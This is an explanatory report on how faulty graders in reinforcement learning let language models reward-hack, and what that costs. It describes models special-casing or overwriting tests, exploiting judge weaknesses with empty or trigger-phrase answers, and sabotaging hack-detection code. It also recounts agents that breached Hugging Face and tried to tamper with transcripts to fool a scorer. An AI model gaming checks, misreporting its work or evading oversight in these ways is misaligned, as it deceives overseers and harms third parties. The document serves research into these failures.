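Graders also reject correct work, and in software tasks this may be the more common error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the tasks.

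The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the tasks, was tests that required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for work the task didn't request. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs in one change, but the task described only one of them and the tests covered all three.

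OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because models failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But if the other 362 tasks were flawless, about 16 percent of the benchmark would still be flawed, even though three experts reviewed every task before its release.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro were broken. A process led by AI agents flagged 200 tasks, and a team of engineers flagged 249. The engineers identified loose tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 percent. Rajan's later attack succeeded on 23 percent of a sample of tasks from the repaired version. Reading tests seems to find fewer loose graders than attacking them does, so a vendor that relies on expert review alone will probably miss many.

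Zhang and colleagues found that tests rejected correct fixes in 55 percent of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged. They confirmed each case by having a model write a different fix that followed the bug report and checking that the tests rejected it. In a sample of 512 tasks, the flaw affected 74 percent of those that a small model never solved and 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Buyers want tasks that models rarely pass, but a low pass rate can mean that a task is either difficult or broken.

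Tests that make a grader accept less wrong work can also make it reject more correct work. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a programming problem on which extra tests cut the share of wrong solutions accepted from 20.3 to 3.0 percent but rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions. The researchers considered this acceptable for a hard problem. A vendor that reports only how many hacks its new tests stop leaves out how many correct solutions they reject.

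### Answer checkers and model judges

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 percent of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers take more forms, they accept 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct.

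How often a grader accepts wrong work depends largely on its settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection is an error. Gupta and Joshi report that the four checkers in that audit accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

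A carefully built grader can do much better. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a grader for scientific outputs on 1,200 prepared cases. The grader accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs and rejected 6 of 400 correct ones. Nobody in that test was trying to fool the grader, so these results measure only its ordinary accuracy.

Model judges more often err by accepting wrong work. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a standard set of mathematics problems in which a model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent and a false-negative rate of 16.2 percent. A rule-based checker's rates were zero and 10.4 percent, respectively. When grading with rubrics, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 percent of medical criteria and 19.8 percent of scientific ones, measured against a panel of stronger models.

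Some judges also accept answers with no content. A single symbol or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:" produced average false-positive rates of 80.6 percent with Llama-3-70B, 14.6 percent with GPT-4o and 6.0 percent with OpenAI's o1. All three are old models, and current judges may resist these particular tricks. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models together are equivalent to about two independent votes.

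The judge's task matters as much as its quality. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gave a small OpenAI model the correct answer and asked it only whether a submitted answer matched. The model was right in 113 of 114 prepared cases, and its one error was to accept an empty answer. Judging is much harder without the correct answer. Of the repair tests that Rajan's judge approved, 61 could be settled, and the judge was wrong about 30 of them.

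### Private training sets

Almost all of these rates come from public benchmarks and public training data. The tasks that vendors sell are private, and so are the results of most developers' checks. Even Reflection AI, which describes its checks in detail, doesn't report what share of tasks are hackable.

Public evidence conflicts on whether graders written by paid experts accept less wrong work than tests taken from old software projects. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 8 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, which has handwritten tests, and 23 percent in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which takes its tests from existing projects. But Yao and colleagues found that 43.5 percent of passing runs on DeepSWE were wrong, compared with 29.2 percent on the original SWE-Bench Pro. A buyer can't assume a private grader is good because an expert wrote it, and would have to check by trying to hack a sample of the tasks.

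## What grader errors cost during training

Two graders with the same error rate can affect training very differently. Random errors usually slow training and may lower the model's final accuracy by a few points. If the model can trigger the errors, training can teach it to do so, and its accuracy on the real task can stall or drop to almost zero.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of $f_p$ and a false-negative rate of $f_n$, and nothing else about an attempt affects these odds. A correct attempt then earns $1 - f_n$ on average and a wrong one earns $f_p$. The difference between them is what the model can learn from:

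$$J = (1 - f_n) - f_p = 1 - f_p - f_n$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0.

If a share *c* of the model's attempts are correct, the average reward is $f_p + Jc$. A correct attempt therefore earns $J(1-c)$ more than the average, and a wrong one earns $Jc$ less. With a perfect grader these gaps would be $1-c$ and $c$, so random errors multiply both by $J$.

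For example, a model might be right in 25 percent of its attempts. If its grader accepts 20 percent of wrong attempts and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, J is 0.7.

| | Perfect grader | Grader with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, correct attempt | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward, wrong attempt | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average reward, all attempts | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Correct attempt, compared with the average | +0.75 | +0.525 |
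| Wrong attempt, compared with the average | −0.25 | −0.175 |

Both distances fall to 70 percent of their original size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rises here from 0.43 to 0.48, so the final signal is about 63 percent of the original.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In their simplified model, the share *p* of wrong attempts changes at the rate

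$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong attempts eventually disappear, however weak the signal. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, the model gets worse until every attempt is wrong. A noisy grader would thus affect how fast the model learns, but not where it ends up.

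The equation also implies that false negatives slow learning especially late in training. Doubling the length of an already long run cuts the remaining share of wrong attempts to a quarter if there are no false negatives, but only to half if there are. This is because when a model almost always passes, its rewards have a very small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies the few failures. False negatives keep the standard deviation larger, which weakens this effect.

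Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 20.8 percent accuracy with a clean grader. With a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0 percent when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives. If a company stops training when its budget runs out, slower learning therefore leaves it with a less accurate model.

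### How much random error models tolerate

The best-known result in favour of cheap graders comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and inverted the rewards for a random 40 percent of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. This reduced J to only 0.2, but the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. When they inverted the rewards for half the problems, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn.

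The noisy grader lost 3.8 points, which is most of what checking answers added. In another experiment in the same paper, Lv and colleagues trained the model without checking any answers, rewarding it for phrases such as "First I need to". It peaked at 70.21 percent before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer. Checking answers raised that peak by 5.6 points, so most of the improvement from training didn't depend on a grader that could identify correct answers.

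The choice of model and benchmark probably matters too. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30 percent of the questions, although J was still 0.4. Some Qwen models' training data seems to have included MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 percent of each problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random or incorrect ones produced little or none, and inverted ones quickly ruined the model.

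More computing power doesn't reliably make up for noise either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the grading of school-level word problems and varied how many attempts two small Qwen models made at each problem. The accuracy gap between models trained with accurate and noisy grading persisted even with far more attempts. Gupta and Joshi offer a possible explanation for such results. Many training runs include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and under that penalty the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on J.

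Wrong answer keys do more harm than random flips, at least when the wrong answer is one the model is already inclined to give. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) built keys entirely from a model's own mistakes. Compared with training on correct keys, training on these lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and 10.0 on problems from AIME, a competition for secondary-school students. The model did no better than one rewarded only for using the right format. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points when 10 percent of keys are wrong, which is a more realistic rate. Only rechecking the keys helped; correcting the training formula for the known error rate did not. This supports Reflection AI's practice of checking stored answers with several models.

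### Errors that the model can trigger

A grader's error rates depend on what the model writes, so they can change during training. Using J to predict training assumes that they stay fixed. The grader in the invoice example initially accepts one of six wrong attempts and rejects no correct ones, so J starts at 0.83, and in theory training should be a little slow. But if the model learns to replace every failed repair with a special case for the tested price, the grader accepts all wrong attempts and J falls to zero. Anyone who measured J before training would have approved the task.

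Egashira and colleagues produced this kind of failure on purpose. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as "332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756", using a grader with a different flaw in each run, and then tested the model on 500 new problems with an exact checker. Before training, the model answered 20.6 percent correctly.

| Grader used in training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
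| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the correct one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two keywords had such different effects because the model learned a different habit with each. It learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the sum correctly, though it stopped improving once nearly every attempt passed. To include the word "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, because it couldn't run code. Training rewarded the invented numbers, and the model lost its existing ability to do arithmetic.

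To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculated what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would have had under an exact grader. A negative value means that attempts with the trigger are worse than the model's other attempts. The team then trained 51 models, each rewarded for a different three-word phrase. Phrases that were common before training and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Rewarding "reason step by", for example, taught a model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy ended at 2 percent. "Let me verify" also had a negative value but was less than half as common, and the model trained with it reached 89 percent.

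A grader with a lower initial error rate can produce a less accurate model. One grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, and at first it accepted fewer wrong answers than a grader that accepted them on both sides. The model trained with it still ended up less accurate, probably because training kept pushing its answers in one direction.

Models also find grader flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a model judge that tended to approve answers with a promising opening. Eventually, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model discovered that the judge accepted empty answers. It settled on them within about 170 steps.

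Difficult tasks may make models more likely to hack their graders. Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to do so failed and it went back to working on the problems legitimately, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate work was seldom rewarded. In one case, a Microsoft model called Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems. When buyers ask vendors for tasks that models rarely pass, legitimate rewards will also be scarce, so those tasks need the most careful graders.

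### Weak tests that did no harm

Some systematic errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises with two sets of tests. The original tests are known to be weak, and a later extension is much stricter. The study trained models from three families with one set of tests or the other, keeping everything else the same and doing five runs for each. It fixed the main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a finding.

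The original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the untrained model's programs that the stricter tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. During training, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems graded by the stricter tests differed by only 0.20 points. Training for twice as long didn't make the undeserved rewards more common.

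The models were making the same mistakes before training, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching a new exploit. This is probably because each exercise's tests had a different gap. A model that passes one set of tests without handling empty lists learns nothing that helps it with the next exercise, whereas "python" worked on every sum. A bug report that quotes the exact price used in the test is more dangerous, because copying tested values from bug reports could earn reward on many tasks.

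The study also offers a way to decide which tests to repair first. Only 16 sample programs per exercise, collected before training, predicted fairly well which tests would later reward wrong code. According to Gupta and Joshi, strengthening the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the undeserved reward. In this case, however, the repairs would have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

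### Rising reward and falling correctness

Let *p* be the recorded pass rate and *q* the share of passing attempts that are actually wrong. The share of attempts that are correct is then $p(1-q)$, and it can fall while *p* rises. If the pass rate goes from 60 to 70 percent while the wrong share of passes goes from 10 to 30 percent, correct work drops from 54 to 49 percent of attempts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

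$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correct work lost as hacks replace it among passing outputs, and the right side is the correct work gained from the higher pass rate.

Their analysis also shows how hacking can reinforce itself. When hacks make up a larger share of the passing attempts, they contribute more to the next update, which makes further hacks more likely. This growth isn't inevitable, because learning to do the task properly can also make the model hack less.

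Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't detect wrongly accepted answers with certainty from its training logs alone. Two training runs could have the same prompts, starting model and grader, but differ in whether all the accepted answers are correct. Their rewards would be the same, so their updates and logs would be too, and no analysis of the logs could tell the runs apart. The proof assumes that the grader never rejects correct work and that the log contains no other information about correctness. A developer can find the errors through an audit, in which someone or something other than the grader determines whether a sample of accepted answers is right. The researchers used such audits to adjust the updates while training a language model whose reward had been rising as its correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the decline.

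*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used an exact grader to measure the gap between a damaged grader's score and the true score. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action by citing the facts that decided it. One damaged grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize extra facts. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight facts when only three mattered. The damaged grader's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact grader instead raised the true score to 0.871.

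Another damaged grader checked only whether the model had answered "allow" or "block". The model got this right almost every time, so in 137 of 150 training steps all attempts at each problem earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. It didn't learn a hack from this grader, but the training run was wasted.

As a better warning sign than the error rate, the study proposes measuring how often a grader prefers the worse of two explanations and whether it tends to score too high or too low. Taken before training and combined with a short trial run, these measurements predicted what kind of failure would occur. When the researchers changed the model and the training software, the measurements didn't reliably predict how large the damage would be.

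With rubrics, no exact score exists, so researchers have to use expensive judges as a stand-in. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, one with a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other with a stronger, considerably more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, and counted the credit as wrong only if all three judged it undeserved.

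| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the medical model's new rewards were for content its answers didn't contain. The judge had often given full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, although its training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the model was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

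Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without consulting the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Moya and colleagues proved that no such signal can be guaranteed to work, but one that works most of the time would still save money.

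Gupta and Joshi report that even when a model was trained with the strong judge, other judges preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4 percent of prompts when they compared complete answers without using the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate and more long-winded, and the rubrics gave little weight to those faults. A company that pays for a better judge but keeps a poor rubric will only get a more accurate measure of how well answers satisfy that rubric.

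### What better graders bought

Most studies that replaced a grader with a better one report modest gains. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes these, all from answer checking:

| Improvement | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A much more accurate answer checker (xVerify) | 0.8 points |
| Adjusting the updates for estimated error rates | 1.2 to 2.8 points |
| A model as second grader, after a rule-based one | 2.3 points |
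| A small model that reviews rejected answers (*TinyV*) | 2.6 to 2.8 points |

The checkers being replaced mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, which slows learning but seldom teaches anything bad. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the gains from removing an error that the model can exploit, which can be much larger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers retrained a judge to resist the tricks that models had found, which prevented all eight of the collapses that the original judge had caused. Another study compared two model graders for programming tasks. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

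A better grader may not need to score every attempt. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact grader for one training step in ten, most of the stalled runs recovered, but the "python" run recovered only when the exact grader took every second step. In a different test, the flawed grader accepted "python" answers only half the time, and the model stopped exploiting the word altogether. This suggests that spot checks that catch half of the hacks could sometimes be enough. But the threshold depends on how much reward the hack earns compared with honest work. A reviewer who catches 20 percent may achieve much less, since training was badly delayed when the "python" grader accepted 80 percent of such answers.

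### Hacking learned from examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate successful attempts, which a flawed grader may have selected, as with SWE-smith. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested how much hacking in these examples is enough to make a model hack during reinforcement learning, using tasks in which the model could overwrite the test program. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, only 1.2 percent of the examples contained hacking. After imitating the examples, two of six models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. At the peak, 80 to 90 percent of their attempts were hacks.

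The other four models hacked little or not at all. Both affected models were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted. Without the contaminated examples, two of eight models still learned to hack, but their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

Rajan judged that between 2.3 and 6.9 percent of passing patches in three public training sets were wrong, which is more than 1.2 percent. The comparison is loose, because most of those patches were probably poor repairs rather than attempts to tamper with a test, and a model may not generalise from them in the same way. Still, a grader that is 98 percent reliable may not be good enough to select examples. Filtering the examples by their true result removed the inherited hacking in *Countdown-Code*, and a developer needs to do this only once per data set.

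### Agents and larger models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also wrote that no one had yet studied grader errors in agent training, the main use of vendors' environments. Some research on this now exists, but the evidence is limited.

*Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, an anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2027, provides the most direct figure. According to Abrich, it found that true capability fell by 7 points when half of the graders in training were too permissive. Abrich does not specify the model or the kind of task. The figure is also hard to apply to commercial training, because a developer would have to know what share of its own graders are too permissive, and by how much.

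*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) offers similar evidence. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on 3,500 environments drawn at random from a public collection, some with leaked answers or missing checks. On average, it did worse on four benchmarks than their own agent, which was trained on a filtered set. But the two sets may have differed in more than the quality of their graders.

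*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6 percent of the tasks in a set of machine-written websites could be completed, so web agents often couldn't succeed through honest work. Small agents learned better after the researchers verified the websites, because a failure then usually meant the agent had made a mistake. *The Verification Horizon* reports that graders designed against particular hacks suppressed those hacks in coding agents and improved results on several benchmarks. It also concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as the model improves.

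Experiments on small models may understate how much grader errors harm the training of commercial ones. Within the range researchers have tested, larger models fared no better. Egashira and colleagues saw the same collapse in a model with 32 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of new credits that were wrong rose by about 25 points in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Much stronger models can find loopholes that these would miss, as the jump in hackable tasks between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 suggests. But they also solve more tasks honestly, so they have less to gain from hacking, and no public experiment has measured which effect is larger.

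## What reward hacking costs after training

A model that has learned to exploit graders may keep doing so when customers or the developer's staff use it. The losses then include code that passes its tests but fails in use, time spent on review and rework, withdrawn models, security incidents and lost trust. Few of these losses have public monetary figures, and most of the figures that exist come from one incident in July 2026.

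### How often finished models still hack

One way to measure reward hacking in a finished model is to give it tasks with no honest solution and count how often it games the check instead of reporting that the task is impossible. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the system card (the developer's safety and performance report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists results for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

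| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Ordinary | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Discourages hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using software on a screen | Ordinary | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using software on a screen | Discourages hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row, but it still hacked a fifth of the impossible coding problems when the prompt discouraged it. Adding such a prompt costs a customer almost nothing, and it usually helped, although Opus 4.6 hacked more often with it on the screen tasks. Most of the work that customers request is possible, so they should see much lower rates than these. (The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, so the test may have had as few as 40 attempts per row.)

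METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted the model's cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

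| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest of these estimates was at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement. It concluded instead from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. No one is billed for the loss of a reliable measurement, but developers and outside evaluators use such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs.

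OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. If a later model cheats much less, it may have become more honest or learned to avoid detection, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The same is true of Anthropic's falling rates.

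### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Customers met this problem early, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. According to its system card, after several failed attempts at a general solution, the model sometimes special-cased the tests, as in the invoice example, or changed them. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It had found the problem before release but only partly fixed it, so it advised customers to watch for special-casing and to instruct the model to write general solutions.

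For its next generation of models, Anthropic monitored training more closely and adjusted its environments and rewards. According to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, these models hard-coded answers 67 and 69 percent less often, respectively, on average, than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic paid for these changes after customers had paid for about three months of extra checking, but neither amount is public.

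Code that passes its tests may also be unusable for reasons other than special-casing. METR has twice asked whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would accept patches that pass the tests.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of its patches was ready to merge. They lacked documentation or adequate tests, or the code was poorly written. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

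At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for engineers, this rework costs $33 to $50 per patch. That is the closest thing to a price for this kind of loss, but it covers more than reward hacking, since the tests never measured much of the missing work. The agent still saved time on the tasks it passed. But a company that counted every passing patch as finished would overestimate the saving by about half, because it would expect to save all of the developer's time instead of two-thirds.

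METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68 percent of them, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were just badly written.

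The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. They also couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. Still, half is far more than the 7.6 percent of passing runs on the same benchmark that Yao and colleagues found wrong by testing the requirements in the prompt. The two figures probably differ mostly because the studies applied different standards. A patch can meet every stated requirement and still be something a maintainer doesn't want to look after for years, and graders built from tests don't reward a model for avoiding such patches.

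### Withdrawing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because training had rewarded the wrong thing. The update, released on April 25, flattered users, endorsed doubtful plans and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

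OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users had in effect become graders, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

The checks before release also failed. The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the evaluation and trial results. Afterwards it promised to add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measured results look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for users.

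Restoring the old version was probably cheap, because OpenAI still had it. The discarded training and staff time cost more, and some users may have acted on bad advice during those days, but there are no public figures for these costs. A developer can roll back quickly only if an earlier version lacks the fault. When a fault develops over a long training run, the developer has to repair the graders and repeat part of the run, or release the model with the fault, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

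### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

The losses so far come from a model doing its assigned work badly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to reward hack also becomes less trustworthy in general.

The researchers began with a pretrained model and taught it about several hacks, in most runs by training it further on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were hackable. One hack ended the test program early with the code that signals success. Another returned an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A third altered the test software so that it reported failures as passes.

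The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. But at about the time its hacking increased sharply, its scores also worsened on tests of behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a cooperative answer. In another test, they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. The detectors it produced were only 65 percent as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned to hack.

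Ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversations, stopped the model from misbehaving in chat but not when it worked as an agent. A developer who checked only its behavior in chat would have approved the model.

Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from hacking, for example by penalising it. The second was safety training on a wider range of situations, including agentic ones. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of attempts, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This probably works because hacking teaches the model to be a rule-breaker only when it goes against the model's instructions. Anthropic has started using the technique in its own training.

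Inoculation costs far less than repairing a grader because it only adds a line of text, but the model still hacks. Of these remedies, only repairing the grader prevents hacking, so developers who use inoculation still need to pay for good graders.

The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose the weak environments, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this effect. It does show that a weak coding grader can cause harm in work unrelated to the tasks it graded, which an estimate that counts only bad patches would leave out.

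### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well the models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

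The incident happened during an evaluation, but in its technical report OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to rewards in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a specific last-updated time, which the interface did not allow it to set. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received the reward. OpenAI reviewed past training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that both cheating and this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

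The two cases need different fixes. In the first, the grader needed a way to tell a copied library from a recreated one. In the second, the task itself was broken, so a stricter grader would only have made every attempt fail. OpenAI reports that it tries to fix such tasks but can't guarantee that every problem in a large training run has an intended solution.

OpenAI also names causes other than faulty rewards. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI had trained the models to persist, and some had much larger budgets for reasoning than its products allow. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join in, and messages from other agents drew them further from their assigned tasks. Safeguards also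 mattered, since in later tests the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in its products could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

The link to training is plausible, but it is based on a trend that OpenAI found in hindsight. We can't tell from that trend whether better graders would have prevented the incident or only made it less likely.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of these had joined the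 attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, but they still wanted to understand the scorer because they wrongly believed it would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

If that account is right, the agents' belief in a stricter grader redirected their effort into faking the evidence instead of making them work honestly. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always targeted the automated scorer, never a human reader.

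Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*) that the models followed the goal they were given, though in an unexpected way. That makes the incident a narrower problem than the hidden aims that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed, but it did not reduce Hugging Face's repair work.

### What OpenAI stopped, rebuilt and delayed

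OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, a week after the attack ended. An alert on June 27 had led staff to suspicious activity by agents in the same benchmark, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

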